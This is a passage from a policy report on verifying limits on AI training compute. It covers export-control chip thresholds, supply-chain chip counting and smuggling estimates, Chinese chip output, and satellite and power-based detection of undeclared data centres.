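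The rule also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (For this purpose, only parts of the chip made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.) Without a density test, a buyer could get around a limit on TPP by combining a larger number of small, efficient chips. The thresholds are as follows:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
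|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both categories, whatever its density, if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. This exclusion covers most gaming cards. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the upper category even if its maker sells it only to gamers.

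### The RTX 4090 and its relatives

Nvidia's technical description lists the RTX 4090 at 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. Multiplying 660.6 by 8 gives a TPP of about 5,285, which is above the threshold. The 16-bit calculation, 330.3 × 16, gives the same result. Nvidia advertises a figure twice as large, 1,321 trillion, but it doesn't count because it includes sparsity. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,840 (990 × 16).

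The most powerful gaming card of its generation was therefore subject to export controls written for AI. The 2025 text of the controls is less strict for it than for an H100, because gaming chips above the threshold can qualify for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For destinations such as China, this means notifying the US government before the export instead of applying for an ordinary licence. Nvidia nevertheless designed a new card for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores. It scores about 4,700, which puts it below the threshold, but it is still an excellent gaming card and nearly as useful for AI.

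The exclusion for gaming products can treat two products with the same type of chip differently. Nvidia's L4 data-centre card performs about 242 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a chip of about 295 square millimetres. This gives it a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, which put it in the upper category. The RTX 4070 Ti gaming card runs the same chip design at a higher speed, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of about 8.7. It scores higher on both measures, but the rule excludes it because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

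This is defensible as export policy, because controlling every good gaming card would burden millions of customers for little benefit, and the L4 is easier to install in a server. But the rule classifies a chip by what its seller intends, and verifying a treaty would require knowing how its owner uses it. The difference matters most for hardware just outside the controls, because a buyer willing to accept some inconvenience can obtain a lot of uncounted computing power.

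A chip factory may not know what a customer's chip is for, so the 2025 rule presumes that advanced processors leaving the factory belong in the upper category and are for data centres. A trusted designer can rebut the presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The number of transistors is easy to estimate from the chip's area and manufacturing process, but it is a crude guide to purpose. The chip in the RTX 4090, a gaming card, has about 76 billion, close to the 80 billion in the H100, a data-centre chip.

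Later rules changed the countries and exceptions around this definition more than the definition itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists changes for November 2026 that include fewer ways to rebut the factory presumption, but no new formula or thresholds. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule abolished several exceptions, but does not list Notified Advanced Computing among them. Some chips scoring above 4,800 may still be licensed for sale to China. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security lets officials consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, such as the H200.

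### From the chip to its use

Until recently these controls applied mainly to shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import an H100 might rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which is consistent with dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP of 15,840 to get about 758.

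That is a small cluster for frontier AI. At the same utilisation as before, 758 H100s would need more than 32 years to complete a training run that takes 100,000 of them 90 days. The threshold makes more sense given that the rule's aims include preventing the companies from running advanced models as well as training them. An agreement that banned only large training runs would need a much higher threshold or a way to examine what the chips are computing.

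The November rule does exempt one use, "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products or videos to show a customer, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But modern recommender systems are often neural networks too, and companies train and run them on the same chips as chatbots. If a data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese video company, whether the data centre's owner needs a licence may depend on which program the company loads, and the company could load a different one the next day.

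The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can become subject to a new licence requirement if the use of their computing power changes. Exporters are supposed to obtain records of the checks that data centres make on their customers, including who owns them, and to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. Evidence about use therefore comes from contracts and company records, and its value depends on whether the people keeping them are honest and well informed.

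This may well not be enough against a determined government. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) judged that verifying end use inside China would be very difficult under the conditions the United States had attached to H200 sales. Buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and China's policy of combining military and civilian development blurs the difference between the two. Thresholds can also fail if a user divides the work among many small rentals. Some members of the working group they consulted thought that if a job could be split across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Under the November rule, that would mean about 76 H100s, which many ordinary businesses might rent. Other members replied that routine work uses so much less computing than frontier training that a well-chosen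 threshold could still exempt most customers.

Gaming cards and AI chips have become easier to tell apart, although products near the boundary are still hard to classify and manufacturers will design chips to fall on the legal side. But it is no easier than before to tell a permitted use of an AI chip from a forbidden one, because removing the graphics circuits only ruled out graphics work, which no treaty would forbid anyway.

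Chip designers could in principle make the second distinction visible too. Google's first TPU did its main calculations on 8-bit whole numbers, which was enough to run a finished model but not to train one in the usual way. If countries filled their data centres with chips that could only run models, inspectors would have much less to worry about. However, Google's second TPU and Nvidia's main data-centre chips could do both jobs, and customers have reason to prefer hardware that can switch between them. Even a chip that is fast only at low precision might still be good for training, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit arithmetic in 2024.

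## Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

Once two governments agree which chips to count, they need to know how many there are and who has them, because accounting for chips limits the size of a hidden project only if the total is right. That total is easiest to establish early in a chip's life, since a few companies make nearly all the world's AI chips and many more buy them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres partly for this reason, and partly because they expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across many sites.

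### The argument from bottlenecks

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same case as the UN Scientific Advisory Board for governing AI through compute. The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable (a government can keep hardware away from someone), quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

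In 2026 these properties hold to different degrees. Large data centres are still detectable, although *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one public catalogue of them covers only about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Excludability has weakened more, because smugglers have moved many chips past export controls and a company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them abroad.

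Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". This is true of one chip's arithmetic speed, but that speed alone can be misleading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of AI hardware, calculates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100 but moves data to and from memory about as quickly. It would count as half an H100 but nearly match one at jobs limited by memory speed, such as writing out a chatbot's answers. Adding up the world's chips has also proved much harder than measuring one. The concentration of the supply chain has held up best, at least outside China.

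### From the lithography machine to the server

In lithography, a chip factory uses light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory makes logic dies for its customers, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Memory companies stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. A packaging plant then joins the logic dies and the HBM with thousands of very fine wires. Most leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Assemblers then build the packaged chips into servers.

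Koopmanschap and Barten name the companies that dominate the first four steps in the table below. The right-hand column lists records that companies probably keep for their own purposes and that a verifier could ask for.

| Step | Dominant companies | Possible record and its holder |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | Serial number, buyer and site of each machine, from ASML |
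| Fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced logic | Wafers processed and good dies obtained for each AI chip design, from TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks shipped to each customer, from the memory makers |
| Packaging | TSMC | Number and serial numbers of finished chips, from TSMC |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others | Which chips went into which server, from the assemblers |
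| Sale | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon; Huawei in China | Buyers and delivery addresses, from the sellers, their design partners and customs offices |

Some manufacturing steps are more specific to AI chips than others. TSMC's most advanced wafers also become processors for phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent by value of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. A verifier could therefore learn little about AI chips from the number of advanced wafers TSMC processed, whereas orders for CoWoS packaging are almost always for AI chips.

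The records are more useful when compared with each other. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, contains eight stacks of HBM. If the memory makers shipped eight million stacks for Blackwell and TSMC reported packaging 900,000 chips, someone would have to explain the other 800,000 stacks. They might be spare stock, defective parts or the memory for 100,000 undeclared chips.

This cross-check would also help catch a factory that overstated its defects. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's, and some of them never work. A factory that got 80 per cent good dies but reported 70 per cent could hide six from every wafer, or 60,000 from 10,000 wafers. It would still need memory and packaging for them, so the companies involved would have to falsify their records to match.

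Those companies are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. This may reassure the US government, but China would be relying on its rival and its rival's partners to count American chips. China would probably want its own inspectors in the factories, or at least access to the original records.

Chips are harder to trace after packaging because more companies are involved and servers can change owners. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, as Epoch AI explains, so their records may end before a chip reaches a data centre.

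### The count so far

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of these could also be traced, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Their figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that measures computing power in H100-equivalents. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million is almost certainly a measure of computing power rather than a count of chips. Inspectors, however, would have to count physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined power of 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s each.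 A missing million H100-equivalents could therefore be only about 250,000 of these chips.

"Traced" also overstates what was done, because nobody followed the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates how many chips were sold from the makers' revenue, then divides them among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It puts the rest in a category called "Other", which includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects and national laboratories. Most of these chips are not really missing. But Koopmanschap and Barten reduce the number of untraced chips from 4.5 million to about a million by judgement, without giving a calculation.

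A small mistake can greatly change the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", an error that had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also treats sales of some lower-grade data-centre GPUs, mainly Nvidia's L40, as zero and leaves out the relatively few chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

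A remainder of a million H100-equivalents would fill ten clusters of 100,000, each able to complete the first section's example training run in 90 days. If one developer controlled them all and could combine them with no extra loss of efficiency, it could finish the run in nine days. To achieve the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want, inspectors would have to leave fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, less than a thousandth of that remainder.

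That comparison is a worst case, since the untraced chips probably belong to many owners in many countries. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million only as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors with access to sales ledgers should also be able to trace chips much better than researchers working from earnings reports.

But they would have to work quickly, because the count stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, and that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026 exceed all the computing power in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. If 5 per cent of those shipments could not be traced, they would add more than a million H100-equivalents to the remainder.

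Some chips are also between the factory and the data centre at any moment. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Inspectors would need to account for the other four million in warehouses, assembly plants and unfinished buildings.

### Old chips and smuggled chips

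If a registry were created now, tens of millions of H100-equivalents would already have been sold. Sellers could identify the first buyers, but some will have resold, moved or scrapped their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the system through declarations when countries join an agreement. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have a fixed number of undeclared old ones to find. Old chips also matter less as new ones get faster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, as 126 H100s.

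Smuggling is a more serious problem because it continues and because smugglers and their customers hide from the people counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

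The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with alleged cases of diversion, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for exaggerated allegations, chips that never reached China and cases nobody noticed. This gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells, and gives 700,000. It is encouraging that the two figures roughly agree, but both depend on guesses about what remains hidden. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is discovered, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

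Earlier estimates were lower but similarly uncertain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Its central estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Counting chips can expose diversion, as one of the largest alleged cases shows. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove that the other chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did, but an investigator could ask the company where they are. In the other very large case, US prosecutors accused employees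 of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. An inspector relying on Supermicro's sales records would have seen what looked like an ordinary customer.

Customs records can be cross-checked in a similar way, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same trade. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later found that, for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit trade, also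 found diverted chips in six months of government records and judged that its findings almost certainly understated the total.

The world count includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia sold them to someone, but it lists them under the wrong owner, probably in "Other". They may therefore make up much of Koopmanschap and Barten's remaining million. That would make the remainder more worrying for an agreement between the United States and China, since much of it would be in one of the two countries. The median estimate of smuggled chips is enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

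### Chips made in China

Chinese production creates a different gap in the count, because a chip made entirely in China may not appear in the records of TSMC, the Korean memory makers or Nvidia. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI computing systems as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and a general lack of transparency.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The chips for 2026 have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship. The estimate for 2026 is based largely on the memory available to Huawei:

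| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, 510,000 of the chips, or about a third, depend on foreign memory. They supply a larger share of the computing power. If each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, the 910C chips must supply about 345,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, and all the chips with foreign memory together supply around 44 per cent.

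Chinese chipmakers seem to depend even more on foreign equipment, though this is harder to express as a percentage. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new logic dies, cannot buy EUV machines and prints its circuits with an older kind of lithography machine, largely from foreign suppliers. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei has also bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, according to SemiAnalysis, partly for its own factories and partly to copy. Sales records for such tools could help a verifier estimate how many wafers Chinese factories can process, but not how many AI chips they have made.

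Even informed outsiders have substantially revised their estimates of Chinese chip output. When the Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's, it used what it called very aggressive assumptions, including that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025. That was double the highest public estimate at the time, but Epoch AI now uses the same figure as its ordinary estimate. Even on those assumptions, the Council put Huawei's computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027.

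Such percentages are more useful for judging who is ahead in AI than for verification, because a limit on training runs applies to an absolute amount of computation, regardless of what a rival has. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill nearly nine clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026 and Chinese companies to make more of their own, so foreign records will probably cover less of Huawei's output over time.

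American negotiators would therefore need access to the factories of SMIC and CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The locations are known, and inspectors could count wafers and memory stacks there much as they would in Taiwan or South Korea. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories could not currently produce frontier AI chips because the plants would be too large and complex, so the obstacle is getting permission to inspect the factories rather than finding them. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other.

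### What a registry and location checks would add

A chip registry would connect these records. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international one in 2024, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. The packaging plant could give each chip an entry with a serial number, and every later owner would have to report sales, moves and disposals. Owners would need to prove they had destroyed discarded chips. Otherwise, they could report working chips as broken and sell them.

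Inspectors would not need to check every entry. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 2 per cent of them. If inspectors pick 150 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips, the chance that all 150 are present is about 0.98^150, or 5 per cent, so they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling takes little effort and works well for registered chips that have been moved, but it cannot detect chips that never entered the registry.

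Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check a chip's location. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could begin at once but requires access to the buildings. The second way is for a server whose location the verifier knows to send the chip a message, which the chip would answer with a reply signed using a secret digital key. The reply time sets a maximum distance, because an owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China.

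The method depends on keeping the key secret. If a smuggler extracted it, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for the chip while the chip worked in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on these checks. The checks would also require new chips or an extra processor beside each old one. If a chip stopped answering, the verifier would be alerted but wouldn't know where it had gone. Because the check gives only a general location, it might not show whether 100,000 chips were in one cluster or spread among a hundred unrelated customers.

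A registry of owners might not identify the users either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These five companies rent chips to customers, train their own models and run products such as advertising systems, and Epoch AI can't tell which of these activities uses the most computing power. Inspectors could know the serial number and location of every TPU that Google owns and still not know which were training its Gemini models and which were running its advertising systems.

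## Finding data centres that have not been declared

A registry can list only the chips that somebody has reported. Unreported chips still need a building, electricity and cooling, and a government that suspects a rival of running a secret cluster can look for those without knowing the chips' serial numbers. Its chances of finding the cluster depend mainly on the size of the site. Outside researchers have become good at finding and measuring the largest AI data centres, but a cluster of a hundred chips could be in almost any commercial building.

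### What outsiders can see

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A hall that draws 100 megawatts must therefore remove about 100 megawatts of heat, day and night, usually with equipment on the roof or beside the walls. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to its catalogue of AI data centres, the combination to look for is cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation connected to the grid. A warehouse may be just as large, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that only lorries and loading areas surround it. These signs vary by country; in China, for example, substations are often indoors.

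A site is easiest to notice during construction. Even the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, show cleared land and new buildings. Construction is also slow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power at 1 to 3.6 years.

Images can also contradict an owner's account. In April 2025 Khazna, a company building a 100-megawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished early that month, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". An inspector could use images to check a state's declarations in the same way.

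Large sites also leave records when their owners buy generators and chillers, hire staff and, in the United States, apply for air-pollution permits for their diesel engines. Secrecy is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because American companies often plan ordinary data centres through obscure holding companies. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belongs to Meta.

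### From chips to megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a data centre needs about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. That makes it possible to compare clusters with other large users of electricity:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | A large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A paper mill, a chemical plant or a university campus |
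| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | An aluminium smelter making about 60,000 tonnes a year, or 100,000 American homes |

The smelter figure is based on an assumed 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium. The figure for homes is scaled down from Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt serves about a million homes.

A utility could search its records for customers whose consumption does not fall at night, which would exclude most offices. But an industrial economy has many other customers that run all night, including chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, enough for a substantial AI cluster.

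### Measuring Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI finds most data centres by following company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then looking for the site in satellite images. Its researchers then look for permits and buy sharper images. For example, after the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

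Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, uses pictures of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, to estimate that it has about 199,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and 237 megawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers and their network. Land clearing began in November 2021. Epoch AI inferred that the first building opened in April 2024, because by then its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked complete for five.

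The researchers then count the cooling units. One Omaha building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The standard industry conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute, so the permit implies about 212 megawatts, almost exactly the model's estimate.

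The next step is to estimate the IT power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. It should be no more than about 1.2 for a Google site, so the seven towers could support at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's timeline lists only 79 megawatts for each Omaha building. Presumably the researchers had other evidence or assumed that much of the cooling was spare. The match with the permit therefore confirms the size of the cooling equipment, but not how much power the computers use.

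Finally, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and network)

For chips such as Google's, it sets this overhead at 1.74. About 45 of the 79 megawatts in each building would then reach the AI chips themselves, enough for 45,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. The images do not reveal what kind of chips they are. Epoch AI infers this from the chips that Google is likely to have owned at the time. The choice makes an enormous difference:

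| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 megawatts | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 megawatts | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 megawatts | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 megawatts | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 megawatts | 401,000 |

An analyst who measured the third building's power perfectly but assumed it held the same chips as the second would miss more than half of its computing power. Analysts can also overestimate a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site with 169 megawatts of IT power but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it appears to use Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export controls.

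Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be half or double its model's estimate. Where it had another estimate to compare, the model came closer, with results between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate, although Epoch had tuned the model using some of the same data. It expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts.

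### How much the catalogue covers

The 15 per cent coverage figure that Koopmanschap and Barten used dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched its catalogue with 13 American sites. By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated the coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The catalogue now has 96 sites, and Epoch AI estimates their combined IT power at 15.1 gigawatts.

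The missing share doesn't measure how many data centres outsiders would fail to find if they tried, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and looks for the largest ones first. But it does most of its work in the United States, where local governments publish permits and companies like to advertise their investments. Finding a site that a government wanted to hide would be much harder.

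Coverage of China is thinner and relies on less evidence. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* uses satellite images and assumptions about chips, but no permits, to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 megawatts of IT power. It describes ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as only "possibly" the owner and user of the chips.

Chinese companies and officials publicise many large projects. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports the opening of another campus in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. Even projects that depend on restricted hardware can appear in public records. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg investigation of data centres that local authorities had approved, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. In the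 Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* cites a speaker at a computing conference in Hunan who said that China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Trying to find all 52 would be a useful early test of satellite analysts' methods.

### Which sizes analysts can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judged how well different methods would work for clusters of four sizes, first if the owner made no effort to hide the site and then if the owner did. These are their ratings for the three main physical methods, by number of H100-equivalents:

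| Method | Access needed | Site hidden? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | None | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | Utilities' cooperation | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
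| Electricity records | Utilities' cooperation | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

These ratings come from comparing the equipment needed at each size with the equipment in ordinary buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

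The main test of the satellite ratings used a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies images of possible data centres. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore gives little evidence of where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary relies on this single analysis and that concealment needs more research, so the ratings for hidden sites are educated guesses.

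Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to the search. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would give analysts a thousand false leads to investigate. If electricity records could rule out nine in ten of those, inspectors might manage to check the remaining hundred. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods for this reason, but the target state might control the utilities that keep those records.

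The boundary will also move as chips improve, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing power. Epoch AI projects that the fifth Omaha building will have about five H100-equivalents per kilowatt of IT power. At that rate, and allowing for cooling, a ten-megawatt site could hold more than 40,000 H100-equivalents. It could complete the first section's example training run in about seven months, whereas a site of the same size with one H100-equivalent per kilowatt would need 900 days. Even 900 days is only a tenth of the delay that Scher and Thiergart want, and a state might have several such sites.

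### Checking a national total

A government could also declare its total computing power, and outsiders could compare this with their own estimates. China already publishes a total. In April 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 1,882 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.

*China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, reported that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing power. The title compares a ministry's figure with one for China's machines on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. The ministry used a measure designed for AI, while the Top500 counts more demanding calculations. Chinese institutions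 have also stopped submitting their most advanced machines to the list.

A comparison with AI chips makes the official total look much less mysterious. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, specifies that the figure is for 16-bit operations. An H100 does about 990 trillion of these a second, so 1,882 exaflops equal about 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in other countries and available to them over the internet. The remaining 1.8 million, close to the official total, are in China:

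| Source of the chips in China | ChinaTalk's estimate, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 |
| Chinese chip designers | 904,000 |

The two totals agree much too roughly to rule out a secret cluster, though they show no sign of a hidden reserve thousands of times larger than the known one. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips alone ranges from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100-equivalents, a gap that would fill eleven clusters of 100,000. It is also unclear whether the ministry counts smuggled chips or military computers.

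China's total computing capacity is also growing quickly. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the official figure for the end of June, and 24 Chasa reports 2,592 exaflops for the end of September. The increase since March equals about 720,000 H100s, so any comparison needs figures for the same date.

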